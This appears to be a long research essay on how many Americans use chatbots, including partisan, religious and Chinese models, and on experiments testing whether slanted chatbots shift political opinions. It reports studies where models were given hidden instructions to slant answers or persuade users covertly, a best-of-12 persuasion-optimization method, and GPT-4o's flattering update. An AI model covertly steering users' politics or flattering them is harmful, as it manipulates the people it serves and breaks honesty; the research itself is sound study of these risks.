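In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, and 49 percent said they used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In March, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults for the research group Epoch AI and asked only about the past week.

| Chatbot | Ever use it (Pew, February 2026) | Used it in the past week (Ipsos, March 2026) |
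|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek | Not asked | 1% |

Grok's audience, 8 percent of American adults, is roughly 20 million people. That's large for a chatbot whose owner keeps adjusting its politics, though ChatGPT's audience is more than five times as large. Pew asked only half its sample about Grok, which was still more than 2,500 people.

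Surveys of this size can't measure how many people use a small chatbot. If Arya had 100,000 American users, a sample of 5,119 adults would contain about two of them.

Pew's report breaks down overall chatbot use by party, but not use of each chatbot, so it doesn't show whether Grok's users are mostly Republicans. The market-research firm EMI Research Solutions found that 18 percent of Republicans and 15 percent of Democrats were familiar with Grok, but those figures don't show how many in each party use it.

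Republicans are about as likely as Democrats to use chatbots, which suggests that the liberal bias right-wing makers complain of has not driven conservatives away. In Pew's survey, 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats used them. In one by EMI Research Solutions, 56 percent of Republicans had recently used ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of Democrats.

Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. But the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for education, industry and occupation.

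Republicans also think better of OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, than Democrats do. In a reputation poll that Axios (2026) runs with Harris, OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans, compared with a one-point gap in 2024. So Republicans haven't abandoned ChatGPT, whatever they think of its answers on abortion. Most questions people ask chatbots aren't about politics, which probably makes an occasional irritating answer easy to ignore.

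### Why people use Grok

No survey here asked Grok's users whether its politics attracted them, but indirect evidence suggests that many came for other reasons. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026) puts active use at 9 percent in May 2026, up 1.5 percentage points since January, while awareness rose 7.5 points. People associated Grok more than its size would predict with relieving boredom, planning trips, dating advice and children's homework. Researching a topic was also a strength in January but a weakness by May. The memo gives no sample size and doesn't cover politics.

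Grok is also more popular with men than with women, which may have little to do with ideology. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini, Copilot* (2026) reports that 11 percent of men and 4 percent of women use it. Men also use Gemini, Copilot and Claude more than women do, so some of this gap reflects a general difference in how many chatbots men and women try.

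YipitData's *32.5% of SuperGrok Payers With Another Paid AI Had a Later Grok* (2026), an analysis of emailed receipts, found that 52.7 percent of paying Grok subscribers also paid for another AI service. In an earlier group of subscribers, those who also paid for ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity were more likely to have a later Grok receipt (32.5 percent) than those who paid only for Grok (25.9 percent). Someone who had left ChatGPT over its politics probably wouldn't keep paying for it. But the analysis leaves out people who get Grok with a paid X account, who may well be the ones who like Musk's politics most.

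Many other people come across Grok without choosing it, because it replies in public on X. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts prompting it in the last week of August 2025. The researchers analysed 41,735 interactions and found that Grok mostly provided information, but that users also brought it into arguments to judge who was right or to take their side. Half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, so Grok's public audience depends on the few replies that spread.

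### How many people ask about politics

Only a minority of chatbot users ask about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent of US adults were doing so in mid-October, shortly before the midterms, based on a survey of 5,273 people. In the February survey, 13 percent of adults said they got news from chatbots.

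Other estimates are higher. In May, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The figure was 17 percent among people planning to vote Republican for Congress, 15 percent among those planning to vote Democratic and 9 percent among the undecided, whom a party would most like to reach. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites estimates of election use ranging from 8 to 40 percent of adults, depending on how the pollster asks. Pew's 8 percent is probably the safest figure for deliberate use during the campaign, because Pew asked a large random sample of people what they were doing at the time.

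Most people are also uneasy about chatbots that take sides in elections. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 adult citizens and found that 73 percent said AI tools shouldn't be allowed to recommend how people vote, while 8 percent said they should. Slightly more, 76 percent, said the tools shouldn't be allowed to give instructions on making weapons. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 59 percent of Republicans, 63 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of independents said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

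The AI text that most people read about politics may come from a search engine. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 62 percent of the registered voters polled in May expected to use Google to learn about candidates. People see those summaries because they already use the search engine, not because they chose them for their political outlook. No partisan maker has a comparable advantage, though Musk comes closest because he owns X as well as Grok.

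### The small partisan chatbots

Gab's chatbot site has a tiny audience by industry standards. The traffic firm Similarweb (2026) ranked it 160,470th among the world's websites in March 2026. The only visit count cited here comes from Indexator, an automated directory of AI companies, which lists 234,000 visits a month without giving a date or method. Indexator also reports that 93,100 people saved Gab's entry but that it was viewed only 3,000 times, so its numbers deserve little trust.

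ChatGPT's site had 5.7 billion visits a month in 2025, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Monthly Visits*, or about 24,000 for every visit to Gab's chatbot. Even if the true figure for Gab's chatbot were several times higher, ChatGPT would still get thousands of times as many visits. Visits overstate the number of people, because someone who opens the site every day counts about 30 times in a month.

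Anyone reading a thread on X can see Arya's replies there, and site traffic doesn't include those readers. More people may have seen Arya on X than on Gab's own site, but the available reports give the number of replies, not the number of readers.

Press coverage of Truth Search, Enoch and Uncensored AI doesn't include user counts, and their use would be hard to measure from outside. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reports that Truth Search began as a public test inside Truth Social, so figures for the whole network wouldn't show how many members used the search tool. Enoch runs offline, so its maker could count downloads from his own site but not how many copies people pass on or never open. Uncensored AI has an app and a website that outside firms could in principle track, but its most widely seen answers reached people as screenshots.

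The lack of figures suggests that the audiences are small, though it doesn't prove it. Companies with millions of users usually advertise the fact, and the makers of these chatbots readily promote their products.

### Religious apps

Bible Chat claims a much larger audience than any of the small partisan chatbots. Its chief executive told Tech.eu in 2025 that it had around 5 million monthly active users, just over a year after its launch. About 70 percent were in the United States, which would be 3.5 million people, or a little over 1 percent of American adults. About 97 percent of users pay nothing. The company had raised €13.4 million from investors that February and eventually wants to reach a billion Christians, so it has good reason to give the most flattering honest figure. There is no outside estimate to check it against.

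A company can choose among several honest figures. Similarweb's *Top AI Tools by Web and App Usage (August 2025 Data)* (2025) defines the three main ones:

- **Website visits** are all the visits to a site in a month, from any device, including repeat visits by the same person.
- **Monthly active users** are the different people who use an app at least once in a month.
- **Downloads** are installations from an app store.

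Total downloads are usually the biggest number for an app because they never go down. Someone who installs Bible Chat, asks one question and deletes it still counts as a download. Even a famous app can have far more downloads than active users. In August 2025, Google's Gemini app had more downloads than the ChatGPT app but far fewer monthly users.

Magisterium AI's apparent popularity depends heavily on whether one counts installs or monthly users. AppGoblin's *Magisterium AI* (2026), an outside estimate, gives the Android version 32,500 installs and about 3,600 monthly active users in April 2026, and the iPhone version 8,800 installs and about 1,300 monthly users in June. Together, the two versions have roughly 41,000 installs but only about 4,900 monthly users.

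These estimates are unreliable. AppGoblin reports 7,000 new Android installs in four weeks, almost twice its estimate of monthly users. Either about half of the people who installed the app never opened it, or the estimate of monthly users is too low.

The phone apps reach only part of Magisterium AI's audience. The chatbot had been available on the web for well over a year when the apps came out in September 2025, and the prayer app Hallow also offers it to its own customers. AppGoblin's figures wouldn't include a priest who uses the chatbot on a laptop to draft homilies. If its maker, Longbeard, counted everyone who reached the chatbot by any route, its total could be many times higher than AppGoblin's without either being wrong.

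Bible Chat's popularity is good evidence that some people want a chatbot with a declared outlook, but not necessarily a political one. Its chief executive says people come to the app with quarrels with a spouse, trouble at work, grief and depression. Few people turn to their party for comfort about a marriage or a death, but a user who has already chosen a church may see an answer in that church's terms as a basic requirement.

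### Chinese models

Chinese models have two different audiences. One is people who use a company's own chatbot, such as DeepSeek's. That audience is small in the United States, where 1 percent of adults in an Ipsos poll said they had used DeepSeek in the past week. It had also been shrinking worldwide, with DeepSeek's site losing more than half of its monthly visits between May and August 2025, according to Similarweb.

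The other audience is developers who download the open-weight models and build on them, and it has grown fast. NIST reported in the autumn of 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Colville and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, more than any other family. Qwen's total downloads overtook those of Meta's Llama around the end of that summer. Some Silicon Valley companies have also begun building products on models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai.

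None of these figures measures how many people read a Chinese model's answers. One download of Qwen could sit unused on a student's laptop or run a customer-service line for millions. The 39 percent is a share of models, most of which probably have few users, and a model fine-tuned to write code or sort invoices may never mention Taiwan. Comparable figures for the use of Chinese models in other countries would help, particularly in Africa and Southeast Asia, where Colville and colleagues expect cheap open models to appeal most.

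Developers seem to choose these models for practical reasons. Colville and colleagues credit the models' growth to strong test scores and much lower costs. They also describe demand for models that governments and companies can control and adapt to local languages. Singapore's digital minister has said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the region's needs. In a survey of 292 European AI users by the research firm Artificial Analysis, 87 percent were willing to use Chinese models, though they would not necessarily adopt them.

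NIST disputes the savings. In its September 2025 tests, one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach a similar level of performance. The tests measured the cost of doing a task, but a developer may care more about being able to run and alter the model without permission. The dispute is about price and quality, and nothing in it suggests that developers outside China choose Qwen because they like its account of Xinjiang.

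Products built on the models can still reflect the models' outlook, as Abeja's and NurAI's did. Colville and colleagues also point out that the licences of Chinese open models generally don't require a company to say which base model it used, so its customers may never find out.

This makes adoption a poor measure of demand for an ideology. A model can spread a government's outlook to a large audience because it's cheap, capable and easy to adapt, even if nobody in that audience wanted the outlook. Partisan makers have mostly used the outlook itself as the selling point instead.

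### What people choose in experiments

Unlike download counts, experiments can isolate the effect of politics on people's choices. Two recent experiments seem to contradict each other.

*Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports three studies of Americans. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,054 adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In the second, 284 people chose whom to consult while checking political facts, with a reward for doing well. They preferred AI to people from the other party by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and to people from their own party by 0.23, although they recognised that all the sources were equally competent.

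The third study used a non-political task, sorting shapes. Its 277 participants still preferred AI to people from the other party, though by a smaller margin (0.19), and had no preference between AI and people from their own party. The researchers conclude that people see AI as neutral and so don't regard it with the suspicion they feel towards partisans.

Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, found nearly the reverse. They showed 2,011 Americans news stories with randomly varied features, including whether the source was AI, a like-minded outlet or an outlet from the other side. People strongly preferred like-minded sources, and they trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from the other side and were just as unwilling to read it. The pattern held whether or not the issue was divisive, and whatever people already thought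 of AI.

The difference probably comes from the job people imagined the AI doing. Many of them already use software to look up disputed facts. Writing the news involves finding out what happened, and readers have little reason to think a machine has done that. Using a chatbot is usually closer to looking up a fact, since the user asks it a question. The fact-checkers also knew that the partisans were no more competent than the AI, while news readers can believe that their favourite outlet is better.

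If people consult AI because they see it as neutral, a chatbot with a partisan label could lose that advantage. Democrats would presumably avoid a chatbot like GIPPR as they avoid Republicans, and even some Republicans might prefer to check a fact with a source that has no partisan label. Neither experiment tested this, because neither offered participants a chatbot with declared politics.

Andrew Hall discusses more direct evidence in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. In the survey of perceived slant he helped run, Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the opposite, but both liked neutral answers most. He also cites research suggesting that people prefer talking to chatbots that share their politics, even though these leave them less informed. He doesn't describe those studies, so it's hard to say how strong this evidence is.

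Both could be true. Someone who compares two answers side by side in a survey can easily notice that one leaves out half the argument. Someone in a conversation sees only one answer, and if it agrees with what they already think, it may look correct rather than slanted. Hall suggests that people are torn between wanting neutral answers on reflection and liking, in the moment, a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear.

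Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, though not over politics in particular. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o strikingly agreeable, and it echoed users' assumptions and moods instead of questioning them. Users' immediate reactions had helped to produce this flattery, but many users objected once they recognised it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would rely less on short-term feedback when training later models.

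A company may therefore conclude that people want agreement if it judges its chatbot by quick ratings, but that they want balance if it surveys them. The considered preference for balance is the bigger obstacle for a partisan maker, because people already know that Arya or Truth Search takes a side when they decide whether to use it.

### Whether chatbots that adapt leave room for partisan ones

If ChatGPT gives conservatives conservative answers, they have less reason to look for a conservative chatbot. Tests with simulated users have found a lot of this pandering. The Algorithms+Elections Project looked for it in real people's accounts and found much less.

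The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races during the last four days of the midterm campaign. A browser extension asked each person's ChatGPT account the same questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on what it has learned from the user's earlier conversations. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

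It was sensible to ask everything twice, because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice in a row, so some difference between answers with and without memory would appear by chance. The researchers could measure that random variation by comparing pairs of answers under the same setting, then subtract it.

Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is about a tenth of a point or less on the seven-point scale. The sources and the tone hardly changed, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised. A few answers changed a lot. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Senate race, the answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of 576 answers to questions about voting contained an outright recommendation, both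 with memory on.

The results are preliminary, and people who let researchers put questions through their accounts may not be typical. The study also covers only what ChatGPT picks up from earlier conversations. Someone who says "I'm a conservative" in the question itself might get a bigger shift, as the simulated users did. But a shift of a tenth of a point wouldn't make ChatGPT resemble Arya for a committed Republican. Memory makes ChatGPT slightly more congenial to its users, who may not notice the change.

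Users can also ask for a partisan answer. Hall built a small web app to show how a company could make this easier. It gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of political viewpoints, including libertarian and MAGA ones. Each viewpoint is a different set of instructions to Google's Gemini. He also sketched versions that would show several viewpoints side by side or have users pick one before they start. He thinks people should choose a slant openly instead of having a chatbot guess it from their history.

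A menu like that in ChatGPT would undercut a product whose only attraction is that it argues for conservative positions. It might also show how many people want such a product. Hall admits that nobody knows how often users would bother to choose, and those who didn't would keep getting the default answer.

The use of religious apps is a reason to doubt that this would replace specialised products. A Muslim who tells GPT-5.5 about their faith gets higher-scoring religious advice than Ansari gives, yet people still use religious apps. Bible Chat has millions of users, if the company's figures are right. Many people probably don't know how much one extra line in a prompt can change a model's answers. Others may trust a product made by people who share their beliefs, or like having a separate place for prayer and scripture. Gab and TUSK could appeal to conservatives for the same reasons, though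 nothing suggests that they have done so on a similar scale.

Some people also want things that a mainstream company is unlikely to supply. ChatGPT may adjust its emphasis for a user who distrusts vaccines, but OpenAI is unlikely to let it adopt Mike Adams's views on them, and it can't run on a phone without connecting to OpenAI. People who want those things will still have to use Enoch or something like it.

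## Experiments on whether slanted chatbots change opinions

People who use a conservative chatbot may get conservative opinions from it, or they may have picked it because they already held those opinions. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning people to chatbots at random. In nearly every such experiment, they took an ordinary model and slanted it themselves, usually with instructions that participants couldn't see. Several partisan products seem to get their slant the same way, but none of these experiments tested Arya, Enoch or Truth Search.

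### Slants that nobody announced

The experiment that most resembles using a partisan chatbot comes from the University of Washington. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and had them talk with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden text added to each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants didn't know the model might be slanted. They had to send at least three messages and sent about five on average.

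In the first task, participants used the model to learn about two obscure subjects, one that liberals tend to support and one that conservatives do. One of the conservative subjects was covenant marriage, a stricter form of marriage that a few states offer. Participants gave their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after. On the conservative subjects, the conservative model made Democrats more favourable than the neutral model did, and the liberal model made Republicans less favourable. On the liberal subjects, the conservative model lowered support in both parties, and the odds of a bigger shift to the right were about four times as high as with the neutral model. The liberal model had no extra effect on these subjects because the neutral model had already moved people to the left.

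In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, read the model's comments, discussed them and made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

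Those are large changes after a few messages, but the money was imaginary, and 48 percent of participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget. People who ask for help with a made-up problem have little reason to resist the advice. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversations, so their results don't show whether the effect lasted.

The slanted models persuaded mostly by what they emphasised. All three versions used much the same rhetorical techniques, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. About 54 percent of the people who got a slanted model noticed the slant, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. But the study had so few participants that the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

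Slanted text can also change opinions without a conversation. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's text, and others read a default, liberal or conservative version by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

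The average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries, 3.57 after the default AI version, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. The default version moved readers about half as far from the Wikipedia score as the liberal one did, although nobody had asked for a slant. Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either. For a conservative maker hoping to replace ChatGPT, the gap between the conservative and default versions, about 0.2 points, is more relevant.

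The liberal summaries shifted the opinions of liberal, moderate and conservative readers, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on readers who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative prompt may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leaning and produced less effective text. If so, someone building a conservative chatbot might do better by fine-tuning a model than by giving it instructions, but the experiment didn't test that.

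Karell told Dolan that the team had deliberately chosen unfamiliar events and would probably have found no effect had it used the attacks of 11 September 2001 (*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 2026). He called the effects modest but thought they might accumulate over many uses.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also used an unfamiliar subject, ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The experimenters randomly gave people search answers slanted for or against it, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. Both had less effect on people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. Oddly, the slant also had less effect on people who trusted AI, but more on those who tended to assume that machines are objective.

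All three experiments show that people adopt opinions from slanted answers when they have few of their own. The experiments are a poor guide to how a chatbot could affect someone's view of abortion or Donald Trump.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Two much larger studies, published together in December 2025, tested chatbots on familiar issues and candidates. The chatbots in both had instructions to change people's minds, so they were closer to campaigners than to slanted assistants.

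In a *Nature* study covering three elections, Lin and colleagues randomly matched people with a chatbot that argued for one candidate (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Two months before the 2024 American election, in a sample of more than 2,300 people, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

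In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect was smaller in the United States, probably because almost everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one person in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland said they had changed how they intended to vote. About a third of the American effect remained at a follow-up.

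The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

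| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

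The third method is the most relevant to small makers. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply and sent the one that the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. A small maker could run such a system cheaply, but would first need tens of thousands of conversations with a measurement of how far each person's opinion moved, which would be much harder to get than the model.

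The successful methods all made the chatbot produce more checkable claims. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions. Moral appeals and storytelling, which are standard techniques among campaigners, worked less well than presenting many facts. In the American, Canadian and Polish trials, too, the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

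In the British study, 81 percent of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but instructions to use more information lowered the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 percent. Combining the most persuasive methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start, but about 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate.

The errors don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors more likely arise because a model asked for 20 facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones. The chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, despite instructions to rely on facts. A right-wing maker who wants an accurate chatbot might therefore need to do more checking.

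A month after a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o, British participants still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift in opinion.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found neither tailored messages nor interactive ones clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British study had roughly the same result for tailoring, but it found that conversation had an advantage of about three points, which is hard to detect without a very large sample.

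Some of these tests included Grok. In the British study, Grok 3 moved people by about 9 points, compared with almost 12 for the best version of GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared Grok 4 with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on immigration and the minimum wage, and Anthropic's models tended to be the most persuasive. In both studies the researchers told Grok which side to argue for, so the results show how well it can argue but not how Musk's own instructions affect its users.

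### Warnings and declared sides

Unlike the slanted models at the University of Washington, Arya and GIPPR announce their politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people believe that a chatbot is biased against their party. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

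Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that models can have biases that AI companies try to correct. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. Half of this last group also read about the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

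Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning. That warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent (plausible range 16 to 40 percent). It also lowered the share of people who abandoned the belief completely from 34 to 22 percent. People who saw the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. There was no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats.

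A warning can work without mentioning a party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that the information may be selective. This warning cut the change in their beliefs by 48 percent. This study and the one on the partisan warning used different subjects and instructions, so the general warning isn't necessarily better.

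These results seem to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that noticing a slant gave no protection. Timing may explain the difference, because people see a warning before they read the arguments, while someone who notices a slant has already read some of them. The evidence for warnings is also stronger, because the researchers assigned them at random to thousands of people, whereas Fisher and colleagues could only compare people who happened to notice the slant with those who didn't.

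A chatbot that declares its side would probably lose some, but not most, of its influence over the other party's supporters. Almost three-quarters of the effect remained even after the strongest warning. Getting those people to use the chatbot at all would be a larger problem because, unlike DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, they could choose another one. The warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

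The comparison isn't exact, since the warning criticised a chatbot that many people thought neutral. Gab labels its own chatbot, and most of its users presumably like the label. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test a chatbot labelled as on the participant's side. Such a label might make people less critical, but their opinions would already be closer to the chatbot's, leaving less to change. In the American election trial, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), chatbots that argued for the candidate a person already preferred strengthened that preference only slightly. An openly partisan chatbot may have more effect when the subject is new to its supporters, as happened with the obscure subjects.

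In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. As the title indicates, polarization fell when the chatbot defied what people expect of its party. Arya mostly does what people expect of a right-wing chatbot, so it would be unlikely to reduce polarization in this way.

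### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in these experiments discussed politics because researchers paid them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people use a slanted chatbot largely for their own purposes. They built a platform that ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, with web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had spent four weeks getting used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

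For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It argued against each person's existing view, at most once per conversation and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of these groups, 632 people, also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

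| | Eight weeks of hidden slant | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions are spread, and 0.034 of one is tiny. The overall shift is only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift in support can't be distinguished from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks also detected no effect.

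One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested money-related topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end of the study. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

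The rarity of the hidden arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even among people who received them the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings for such arguments got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. This is evidence against Karell's suggestion that small effects might accumulate, at least over two months and a handful of brief mentions.

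People who used the slanted version were also somewhat more likely to call the platform biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, so most people probably noticed nothing, but the slant put users off more than it changed their opinions.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have fixed opinions about it, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Both choices should have made persuasion easier than it would be for a company. But their instructions to the chatbot were deliberately restrained, so the experiment doesn't show how much a maker could achieve by slanting a chatbot's answers on every political subject, training it to be more persuasive or having it argue at length, as Arya does.

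Such a maker would still depend on users asking about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 5.75 percent touched on any political, policy or social issue. People who choose a partisan chatbot very likely ask about politics more often, but they are also likely to have firmer opinions.

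The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up when they saw how small the effect was, so the experiment doesn't show how long it lasted. They had better evidence of duration from an earlier test on the same platform, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

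Nobody appears to have published a field study that follows users of Grok, Arya, Truth Search or any other purpose-built model and measures whether their political opinions change. Grokipedia has attracted a good deal of research, but *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reports that this work has mainly compared its articles with Wikipedia's. Such comparisons can't show how the articles affect readers.

The best large-scale evidence from real use concerns ChatGPT, which wasn't built to take a side. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release. It measured each comment's slant by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative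 users' more conservative, by enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30 percent of their side. The comments also became less hostile.

The change was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed more signs of AI help. AI-assisted comments tended to echo the post they replied to. Wang and colleagues ran several checks to rule out other causes, such as the 2022 midterms. But their study measures what people posted, and a comment that ChatGPT helped to write may not reflect a change in its author's beliefs. The study also describes a chatbot that reinforces both sides, which a partisan maker wouldn't want.

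### A rough estimate for Grok

There is no field evidence on how much a chatbot like Grok moves national opinion, so the effect can only be estimated roughly. About 8 percent of American adults use Grok. Across all chatbots, 49 percent of adults use them and 13 percent get news from them, or about 27 percent of users. If the same share of Grok's users get news from it, they make up about 2 percent of adults. If Grok shifts each of them by 3 points on a 100-point scale, a figure between the two American results for Trump and Harris, the average shift over all adults is 0.08 × 0.27 × 3, or about 0.06 points.

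The 3-point figure is an assumption and probably too high. It comes from chatbots instructed to persuade, whereas the hidden slant in Velez and colleagues' experiment had about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion. The same ratio would reduce 0.06 points to 0.006. If two-thirds of the effect faded, as happened in the American election trial, 0.06 would become 0.02. The overall shift would also be smaller because some of Grok's users already hold the views it expresses, and because its answers have moved left on some subjects and right on others, so some of the effects would cancel out.

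But the sum also leaves out things that could make Grok's influence larger:

- People may use Grok for months, while the 3 points come from a single conversation. Eight weeks of brief mentions didn't add up to much, but nobody has tested months of open argument on many subjects.
- An average over all adults hides small groups. In a circle of X users where half got their news from Grok, the same 3-point effect would produce an average shift of 1.5 points. A shift concentrated in a close race would also matter more than one spread across the country.
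- People who don't get news from chatbots may still ask Grok about history, health or the economy, and take in a slant without thinking of the question as political.
- Many people see Grok's answers without using it, through its public replies on X, screenshots, and other companies' chatbots that cite Grokipedia.

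## How an undisclosed slant could be detected

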